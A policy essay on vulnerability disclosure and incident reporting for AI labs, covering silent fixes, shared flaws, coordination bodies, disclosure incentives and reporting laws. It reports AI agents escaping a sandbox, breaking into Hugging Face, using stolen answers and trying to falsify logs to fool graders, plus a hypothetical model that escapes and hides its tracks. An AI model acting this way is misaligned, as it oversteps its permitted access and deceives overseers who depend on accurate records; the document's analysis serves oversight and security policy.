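The strongest argument for a silent fix is that attackers read advisories too. *Network Security*, an economic model of disclosure, starts from the observation that announcing an update protects only those who install it and helps hackers work out the flaw. Anyone who updates late is then worse off than before the announcement.

JFrog announced and patched a critical flaw in Artifactory on 28 August 2026, soon after the summer's incidents. Attackers were using it by 1 September, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the next day, according to The Stack. Customers who took a week to upgrade were still vulnerable when the attacks began.

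Staying silent would probably not have helped them much, though, because attackers with AI can quickly work out a flaw from its patch, as Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* also warns. A vendor that releases a patch without a notice may therefore alert skilled attackers to the flaw while leaving its customers unaware of it. Anyone could read Anthropic's own sandbox fix for four days before Claude Code users received it.

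The public notice of 28 August also helped customers in ways that a silent fix could not. JFrog included a temporary protection for those who could not upgrade quickly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security repeated the warning in its *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) and later added that CISA had listed the flaw. Anthropic advises companies to patch everything on CISA's list immediately, then rank the remaining flaws by a score that predicts which CVEs attackers will use. Both steps depend on CVEs, so companies that follow this advice will miss any flaw that Anthropic fixes without one.

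How much notice to give should therefore depend mainly on who installs the fix and whether anything may already have leaked.

| System | Who installs the fix | Suitable notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, with good evidence that nothing leaked | The vendor, for everyone at once | A silent fix, then a brief public summary |
| Hosted service that may have exposed data | The vendor | A prompt message to the users affected |
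| Coding agent that updates itself | Most copies update automatically, but some users stay on old versions | An advisory and a CVE within a few days of release |
| Self-hosted software such as Artifactory | Each customer | An advisory and a CVE with the release, plus a temporary protection if there is one |
| Open-source component | Every project that includes it | An advisory as soon as the fix is public |

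Briefly delaying the advisory for a self-updating agent lets most users receive the fix before the flaw draws attention. The delay should last only days, because users who have pinned an older version remain exposed and gain nothing from waiting. The same delay would be a mistake for self-hosted software, because customers may not upgrade until an advisory gives them a reason.

An advisory can list the affected versions, what was at risk and which keys users should replace, without explaining how the attack works. JFrog withheld even the CVEs for its October fixes. This denied attackers some detail, but it also kept scanners from identifying the customers who most needed to upgrade. A CVE with a one-line description would have let scanners identify those customers, and attackers would have learned little from it that they couldn't learn from the new release.

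## How can a flaw that several labs share reach all of them?

A CVE helps only the people who run the product it names. If six products have the same flaw, one vendor can publish a clear advisory while users of the other five learn nothing. Rival labs can share a flaw because they buy from the same supplier, their software contains the same copied code, or they use the same chips.

### Copied code and shared chips

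A shared flaw is easiest to fix when it comes from a common supplier. JFrog could write one fix for Artifactory, and OpenAI and every other customer could install it. When projects have copied flawed code, each one needs its own repair.

In 2024 the security firm Oligo found a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its language models, that let an outsider who could reach the server over a network run code on it. Oligo then searched other serving frameworks, the programs that load a model's weights and answer requests, and found nearly identical mistakes. Developers had adapted whole files from one another's projects, and one file in SGLang began with a note that it came from vLLM, another framework. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* records how each project responded.

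| Framework | Developer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Fixed in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Fixed in May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | Fixed in May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | Fixed in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft, for research | No fix |

Meta's fix was public seven months before the fixes for vLLM and TensorRT-LLM. Anyone who studied it in that time could have looked for the same mistake in other software, as Oligo did. A scanner checking for Meta's CVE would not have flagged vLLM, because vLLM's flaw had a separate CVE. Oligo published its full account in November 2025, when The Hacker News covered it in *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025).

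Oligo sells a tool that detects such flaws, so it has a reason to make the pattern sound alarming, but the CVEs and most of the fixes are public. SGLang's list of adopters includes xAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, but it doesn't show which of them use it for their most valuable models. Oligo points out that coding assistants tend to repeat common examples, including unsafe ones, so labs that use similar assistants could make the same mistake without copying from each other.

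A flaw in a chip can spread even more widely. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) disclosed a flaw in some graphics processors, the kind of chip that does most AI computation, that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory. The researchers used it to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. The flaw affected some chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA confirmed that its chips did not have it, so most large AI data centres were probably unaffected. A similar flaw in NVIDIA's chips would have affected most of the leading labs at once.

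### Whom to tell, and in what order

Trail of Bits reported LeftoverLocals to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. Three days later CERT/CC began contacting the chip makers and set a provisional publication date of 11 December. AMD and Qualcomm replied that week. The Khronos Group, which maintains programming standards for these chips, received the report on 22 September, and software companies such as Google and Microsoft joined the disclosure later.

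This order is sensible because the chip makers needed the most time, and the software companies could add their own protections once they understood the problem. CERT/CC expected a full solution to need cooperation between hardware makers, library maintainers, programmers and standards bodies. An AI lab that only rents the chips would normally come late in this order, although it may have more to lose than most customers.

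In November 2023 Trail of Bits postponed publication to 16 January 2024 because vendors had asked for more time, but the 125 days they had in all still weren't enough. Apple first responded three days before publication. AMD's devices were still vulnerable at publication, and AMD updated its advice on protection in July 2025, according to the revision history of its *GPU Memory Leaks*. Involving more companies did help identify affected chips. Two days before publication, Google reported that some Imagination chips had the flaw, though Trail of Bits had not seen it there in its own tests.

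Waiting until every vendor is ready quickly becomes impractical as the number of vendors grows. If each vendor independently has an 80% chance of finishing its fix by the agreed date, the chance that all of them are ready is about 33% with five vendors (0.8⁵) and about 11% with ten. The coordinator will usually have to either publish while some customers have no fix or keep every customer uninformed for longer.

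One vendor can also decide for the rest when a flaw becomes public. If the first vendor to finish its fix publishes it two weeks early, attackers can study the fix and then attack the products that don't have one yet. The early publisher's own customers are safe, and it may win praise for speed. About the only sanction is to leave that vendor out of the next early warning, which would hurt its customers too.

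CERT/CC's general advice, as described in HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, is that the finder should keep asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has guidelines for cases with many vendors. Earlier guidance had concentrated on one finder dealing with one vendor, according to Security Magazine's *FIRST updates coordination principles for multi-party vulnerability coordination and disclosure*.

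CERT/CC has also tried to put this practice into a form that software can follow. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposes a protocol that tracks three things for each participant: how far it has got with the report, whether it has agreed to an embargo, and what has happened to the flaw. Each has a fixed list of states and permitted moves between them. If one vendor has accepted the report and the embargo while another has only received the report, the coordinator can see that the second vendor has not promised secrecy, and can settle that before sending it more detail.

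Vultron could prevent misunderstandings, especially when companies use different tools to manage their reports, but it can't stop a company from breaking an embargo. CERT/CC describes it as a set of features for other products to adopt, so its usefulness depends on how many products adopt them.

Coordination also depends on maintainers responding. CERT/CC published three flaws in SGLang in May 2026 and another in July, both times without a patch or a response from the maintainers. A further note covers six more, including one that could let an outsider copy a model's weights, and CERT/CC's attempts to coordinate failed again. The maintainers had also not replied to CERT/CC about a flaw published that April, but the project later accepted a contributor's fix, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*. Companies that rely on SGLang could write such fixes themselves or pay someone to handle the reports,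 and either would cost far less than having a model stolen.

### One form for many recipients

A finder who doesn't go through a coordinator may have to fill in a different form for each affected company. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to replace these with a single form. They compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

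The team identified five problems:

- Many AI researchers did not know that the reporting channels existed, or which one to use.
- The systems accepted different kinds of flaw and classified them differently.
- They asked for very different amounts of information, from 7 fields on OpenAI's bounty form to 53 on MITRE's.
- Recipients seldom passed reports on to others who needed them.
- Most gave no guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as child sexual abuse images.

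For shared flaws, the problem that matters most is that AI developers may not pass reports to competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they do, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Eight of the 12 systems had some form of coordination with other organisations. Only three accepted anonymous reports.

A finder using FLARE-AI answers three yes-or-no questions, which determine what the form asks next. Six answers are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. The finder can download the finished report or send it to any of several dozen developers, agencies and databases. If the report names a particular model, the system suggests the developer and other suitable recipients. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so attackers cannot steal a collection of unfixed flaws from it.

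This would work well for a jailbreak that succeeds against several chatbots. It would work less well for flaws in isolation infrastructure, because the form can't be used to determine which labs run a faulty sandbox program. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through the AI supply chain for future work. Sending details of an unfixed flaw to dozens of recipients at once would also abandon the gradual approach used for LeftoverLocals. A report of a flaw in a shared component should go first to only the vendor and a coordinator.

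An earlier paper, Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025), called for a Disclosure Coordination Center whose staff would receive reports and pass them to the affected data providers, developers and model hosts. The staff could decide who needs to know immediately and who can wait, which an automatic form cannot do reliably. Nobody appears to have opened such a centre. FLARE-AI has a public demonstration version, and several organisations have committed to connecting to it, but there are no results yet on whether it speeds up repairs.

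CERT/CC already does much of this work for security flaws, so expanding it would probably be quicker than founding a new organization. It lacks a way to know which labs use a component. Each lab could give it a confidential list of the software in its sandboxes, weight storage and agent tools, and receive a warning when a report concerns something on the list. The lists would be valuable to attackers, so CERT/CC would have to keep them offline or hold only the detail it needs to send warnings.

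### The channels that labs already have

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main channel between rival labs. In March 2025 its members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) divides this information into weaknesses in frontier models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, and dangerous capabilities.

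An attempt to steal weights clearly fits the Forum's agreement. A flaw in a package server fits less clearly, because the agreement's examples of weaknesses are jailbreaks, hostile inputs and poisoned training data. The agreement also limits recipients to nine kinds of use, which include repairing their own systems but not warning the vendor of a faulty component. A lab that shares an infrastructure flaw through the Forum should therefore also report it to the vendor.

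Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their defences, but it gave no numbers. A commenter complained in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement isn't public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI used the channel to warn other members about Artifactory. Labs outside the Forum, such as xAI, may hear nothing, although the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members. The Forum's public work still focuses more on behavioural flaws. In November it proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared to the scoring system for ordinary vulnerabilities.

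The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a wider channel, an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. Banks, hospitals and other industries already have ISACs, through which companies warn one another about attacks. In February 2026 an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, could give no completion date and described an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By November the White House had an AI task force that did not include CISA. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

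IT-ISAC, the existing centre for technology companies, objected to the plan early on. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the bodies that already exist. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that answer, but if there are too many channels, a lab with an urgent warning might have to guess which ones its rivals are watching. A private organisation in Florida has called itself the AI-ISAC since October 2025. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported that an NVIDIA-backed alliance announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange in August 2026.

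Anthropic created another channel in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gives about 50 organisations access to its Mythos model so they can look for vulnerabilities. The organisations include Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models. At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the program. Quartz reported that, according to Anthropic, the partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers.

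Critics objected that this left smaller organisations unprotected. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". In May Anthropic loosened the terms. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that partners may now share findings with others, including security teams at other firms, government agencies, open-source maintainers and journalists, as long as they follow responsible disclosure practices. Findings therefore don't all have to pass through Anthropic, which could have become a bottleneck, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

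The new terms are clearly better, but they let each partner decide whether to share, and a partner may see little benefit in helping a competitor.

### What a lab gains by warning a rival

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented labs, each discover a weakness in their own systems that the other lab also has. A lab loses 2 points when it shares a discovery, because sharing takes staff time and reveals something about its systems. It gains 5 points when it receives one. Alder's score comes first in each cell.

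| | Birch shares | Birch keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder shares** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **Alder keeps quiet** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Alder scores 2 points more by keeping quiet, whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. If both keep quiet, they score nothing, although they could have had 3 points each.

The table omits some reasons real labs have to share warnings. Agents that escape from Birch might attack Alder, or an accident at Birch might lead to restrictions on both labs. If a warning saves Alder more than 2 points by preventing such harms, Alder should send it even if Birch never sends one back.

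Alder may also need a supplier's help to fix the flaw. If a proper fix is worth 3 points to Alder, reporting the flaw to the supplier leaves it 1 point ahead, and Birch gets the fix too. The incentive to share is weakest for a misconfiguration, such as the unintended internet connection in Anthropic's test machines, because a lab can correct its own settings without a supplier.

Reciprocity can help, because labs keep finding flaws. Suppose each lab shares for as long as the other does, and stops for good if it catches the other keeping quiet. Staying silent then gains a lab 2 points once, but puts at risk the 3 points it would have earned in every later round. Sharing is worthwhile if

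2 ≤ *q* × 3*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

where *δ* is the chance, after each round, that there will be another, and *q* is the chance of getting caught. If labs always catch each other, *δ* has to be at least 40%. If they notice only a quarter of the time, it has to be at least 73%. The second case is more realistic, since a lab that hides a flaw looks just like a lab that never found it.

A lab loses less by sharing a flaw if it can report anonymously. If three-quarters of Alder's loss comes from what a report reveals about the lab, Alder loses only half a point by reporting anonymously. But Birch can't reward a lab it can't identify, so anonymity weakens reciprocity. Anonymity also works poorly in a small group, where the details of a flaw may identify the sender.

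A neutral coordinator can avoid this problem by recording who contributes without telling the other labs who reported what. It could also make silence easier to detect by asking every lab, once a flaw is public, when it first knew. An embedded assessor could check the answer against the lab's records. A higher membership fee or a public rebuke would be a safer punishment for a lab that hid a flaw than withholding warnings of serious flaws, which would endanger outsiders whom that lab's models might attack.

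The labs do cooperate when they face a common threat. *Frontier Model Forum* cites Bloomberg reporting that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese competitors that were copying their models' abilities. Such copying hurts all three labs, and each reveals little about itself by warning the others. Reporting a sandbox flaw reveals more, so this cooperation may not extend to sandbox flaws.

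### Is competition law a real obstacle?

Competition law forbids rivals to fix prices or divide up customers, and it can make company lawyers nervous about any regular exchange between them. The Forum's agreement includes legal and technical safeguards for antitrust compliance. But a report that code can escape from a sandbox program contains no information about prices or products. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 explicitly exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange such information, including information about vulnerabilities, for security purposes.

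That exemption has become uncertain. Congress extended the act only until 30 January 2026, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described a House proposal to extend it until 30 September. In mid-November the act was again close to expiring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). If it lapses, lawyers will have less to rely on when they approve warning a rival about a flaw, though the lapse itself will not make such warnings illegal.

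Fear of prosecution can stop people from talking even if prosecution is unlikely. The US Department of Homeland Security used to run a council in which companies could discuss incidents with some protection from antitrust and regulatory consequences. Its replacement lacks that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, called on the government to address the legal risks that keep companies silent. The replacement serves critical infrastructure in general, but an AI lab's lawyers would probably notice the same lack of protection.

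Some kinds of cooperation would carry legal risk. Labs that agreed to stop buying from a supplier with a poor security record could face accusations of a boycott, and an agreement to delay new models until everyone had patched would directly restrict competition. Excluding smaller developers from warnings might also create legal risk. Labs can avoid most of this risk if they tell each other only which component and versions are affected, what the flaw allows and any temporary protection, and if each lab decides for itself what to do next.

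## What must be reported to governments?

Labs warn one another voluntarily, but several laws now require companies to report some security failures to a government, which could then warn suppliers and other labs. Most of these duties begin only when somebody attacks a system or suffers harm, so governments may never learn of a flaw that lets a model out of its sandbox but hurts nobody.

### Who must report, and how fast

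The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. It is the only law in the table that requires companies to report vulnerabilities themselves, while the others concern incidents.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | The product's maker, to a national response team and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA | Early warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report later | Not automatically, but the maker must inform affected users |
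| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | Labs that signed the code, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Only an anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
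| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as in California | Developers of frontier models, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Only an anonymised annual summary, from 2028 |
| US securities rules | A cyber incident that is material to investors | Listed companies, in a filing | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | Yes |

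Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company files once, through a platform that ENISA runs, and the national team that receives the report normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The deadlines run from when the company learns of the problem. A customer's complaint or a news story is enough to start them, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

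The duty can also apply to AI labs. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the maker of a finished product must report an exploited flaw in a third-party component once it confirms that its own product is affected. A lab that builds a supplier's sandbox program into a coding agent may therefore have to report an exploited flaw in that program. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that organisations that support open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they take part in development. Volunteer groups without such an organisation have no equivalent duty.

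The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. Labs have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which explicitly includes the theft of model weights or a model copying itself out of the lab's systems. A lab that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, is still bound by the act.

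New York's law is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* identifies the 72-hour deadline as a remaining difference. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

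Only the US securities rules, adopted in 2023, require companies to report directly to the public. They apply once a company's shares are listed, so Anthropic's move to the stock market is relevant. A listed company may leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and the US attorney general can delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

### A model gets out and harms nobody

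Alder, the invented lab, is testing a model in a sandbox. The model uses a previously unknown flaw in a supplier's package server to reach the internet. It reads a few public web pages and stops when the test ends, and nobody outside Alder loses anything.

Alder uses the package server but does not make it, so the Cyber Resilience Act does not require Alder to report anything. The supplier must report the flaw if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. A criminal or a spy would fit that wording, but a model trying to do well on a test is not obviously a malicious actor, and neither is the lab that ran the test. The supplier might instead have to report the event as a severe incident, a category that includes events that could weaken a product's security functions, but it is unclear whether an event inside one customer's test network counts. The act also allows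 Alder and the supplier to report voluntarily.

The EU code probably requires no report, because the escape caused no serious harm and no serious breach. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Alder's model deceived nobody, so Alder does not have to report the escape to California, and the same would be true in New York. If Alder is publicly listed, a brief escape is unlikely to be material to its investors.

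No law in the table clearly requires Alder to tell any government, or even the supplier, what happened. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to report flaws in the components of their products to whoever maintains those components. That requirement will not apply here, because Alder only runs the package server internally.

Small changes to the story give very different results.

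| What else happens | Cyber Resilience Act | EU code | California and New York | US securities rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Probably no report | Probably no report | No report | No report |
| The model hides its tracks from Alder | Probably no report | Probably no report | A report if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | No report |
| The model breaks into another company | Unclear | Probably a report within 5 days | No report without injury, catastrophic damage or dangerous deception | A report if the event is material to a listed company |
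| A thief uses the flaw to copy Alder's weights | The supplier reports within 24 hours of learning of it | A report within 5 days | No report unless somebody is injured or catastrophic harm follows | Almost certainly a report, if Alder is listed |

The oddest gap is in the last row. SB 53 covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of the most capable model in California, and the lab would have no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The harm might come a year later, when tracing it to the stolen model would be difficult. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same condition.

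California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Alder's escape could appear in such a summary, but the law does not require Alder to include it. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a lab can legally bind itself to report more than the law otherwise requires. If Alder promised in its framework to report every sandbox escape, failing to report one would break the law.

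### Why California got no report about Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face happened within seven months of SB 53 taking effect. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a more cautious view in July. They ruled out the three categories that require harm, then questioned whether the deception category applied. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by using stolen answers, but perhaps they just used every available means to solve the task. The law also excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past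 California's AI Law* took this exclusion to cover OpenAI's test, but the test was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks, not deception of OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of a materially higher risk of catastrophe would be the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited damage and injured nobody.

After both assessments, OpenAI's report of 26 August and the outside investigation published at about the same time showed that agents had tried to falsify some of their own logs. This strengthens the case for deception, although the agents seem to have been trying to fool automatic graders, not OpenAI's monitors. The state could reasonably reconsider the question. But a lab has only 15 days after discovering an incident to decide whether to report it, and in this case the relevant facts took weeks to establish. If labs must report only once someone has proved deception,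 governments will often get no report when one would be most useful.

The public depended on what OpenAI chose to release. The outside investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later opened an investigation, which lets him demand answers, but only after the event.

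In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; see also Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had already discussed its own incidents publicly, so a wider reporting duty would mainly expose its competitors' failures. That gives OpenAI a self-interested reason to ask, but the change would still be good.

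A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to capture every security failure at an AI company. That is a fair concern, since a small state team could be overwhelmed by trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena answer that the reports take little effort to write, because the law requires little more than a date and a short description. They would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and let companies report less urgent events periodically. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

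Under a workable rule, a lab would report within 72 hours if someone copied its weights or a model entered another organisation's systems. It would report escapes like Alder's in the quarterly summary, naming the faulty component and the date on which it told the supplier. Including the date would take almost no effort and would show whether labs tell suppliers about the flaws they find.

The state would also need to act on the information. SB 53 lets California send incident reports to its legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but it does not list the supplier of a faulty component or other labs that use it. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies directly, which would help most when the flaw is in shared infrastructure.

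### The promises of autumn 2026

The federal government has preferred agreements to rules. On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds internal monitoring as a fourth layer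 and notes that federal legislation could follow.

The accord now has deadlines. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

None of these accounts describes a duty to report vulnerabilities to the government, a supplier or anyone else. The standards could still cover vulnerabilities by requiring each lab to log every flaw in its isolation infrastructure, with the dates it was discovered, reported and repaired. An auditor could then check the log against the lab's own records, and would learn much more than by checking only that a policy exists.

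The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, comes slightly closer. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reported that the signatories promise shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines. An alert about an escape might mention the flaw that made it possible, but the promise would not cover a flaw found before anything went wrong, even though that is the best time to share it.

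### What governments may do with a report

Reporting a flaw to a government early carries risks. The report may leak, an agency may keep the flaw secret for its own use, or officials may act on the report before anyone has checked what the flaw means.

The EU's new platform illustrates the first danger. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* points out that the platform will build up a registry of exploited flaws, often with no fix yet, which would be an extraordinary target for attackers. As some protection, the EU lets a national team delay passing a report to other countries in exceptional circumstances, on terms the Commission set in December 2025. The first notice can also be brief. The maker has to identify the problem and the countries affected, but does not need to finish a technical analysis first.

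Leaks from governments have done great damage before. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. Many users still had not installed the patch in May, when the WannaCry worm used the tool to shut down computers in British hospitals and many other organisations.

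The United States uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to keep such flaws secret. Under a charter published in 2017, agencies submit newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. A board weighs each flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against the danger to users, and either tells the vendor or withholds the flaw and reviews the decision later. The intelligence agencies sit on the board alongside departments such as Commerce and Treasury. The government reported disclosing 39 vulnerabilities through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it withheld, so outsiders cannot judge how often it chooses secrecy.

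China has gone further. Since September 2021, it has required companies that provide network products there to report vulnerabilities in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. In *Sleight of Hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how the ministry shares these reports with bodies connected to China's main civilian intelligence service. They could not show that a particular report led to a particular attack, but the arrangement lets the intelligence service see flaws before vendors have fixed them.

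The Chinese rules also restrict sharing between labs. A finder in China may tell a foreign vendor about a flaw in its product, but may not give unpublished details to other foreign organisations. A Chinese lab that found a hole in a popular sandbox program could therefore warn the program's maker but not OpenAI. In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after its staff reported a very serious flaw in the logging software Log4j to the software's maintainers but did not promptly tell the ministry. If a Western lab reports a flaw to a supplier that sells in China, the supplier may have to tell the Chinese government two days later.

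### Amazon, Anthropic and the White House

Governments can also overreact when a company's security finding reaches political leaders, as the dispute about Anthropic's model Fable 5 showed in June 2026. That finding concerned a model's safeguards rather than isolation.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the government suspended all access to both under export-control law, and Anthropic had to disable them for every customer, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alarmed the administration, which also feared that China could get access to Mythos.

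Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 write proofs of concept for software flaws. Such demonstrations help attackers, but defenders need them to understand and fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of the findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* covered an open letter that called for an end to the restrictions and argued that several competing models could also write these proofs of concept. Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed it. Amazon would not discuss what it had told the government.

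We don't know exactly what Jassy said or what other intelligence the officials had, so it would be unfair to blame the outcome on Amazon alone. But the process was poor. *Policy Pulse* noted that the government had published no technical threshold and that outsiders could see no way to appeal. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but it also sells its own AI models. If one call can take a competitor's product off the market in three days, companies will have a reason to take their findings to politicians instead of the vendor.

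A similar reaction to a sandbox flaw could do more harm. Suppose Alder reports that its model escaped through a component that Birch also runs, and the government suspends Alder's model. Birch still relies on the faulty component to contain its own models, and it has now seen that reporting a flaw can get a model suspended. The useful response would be to get the component fixed and check every lab that depends on it.

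An executive order issued before the dispute called for a Treasury-led clearinghouse for AI security reports. If it has enough technical staff, officials could use it to test a finding before they act on it. Axios raised doubts about the staffing after several people left the White House and CISA was sidelined.

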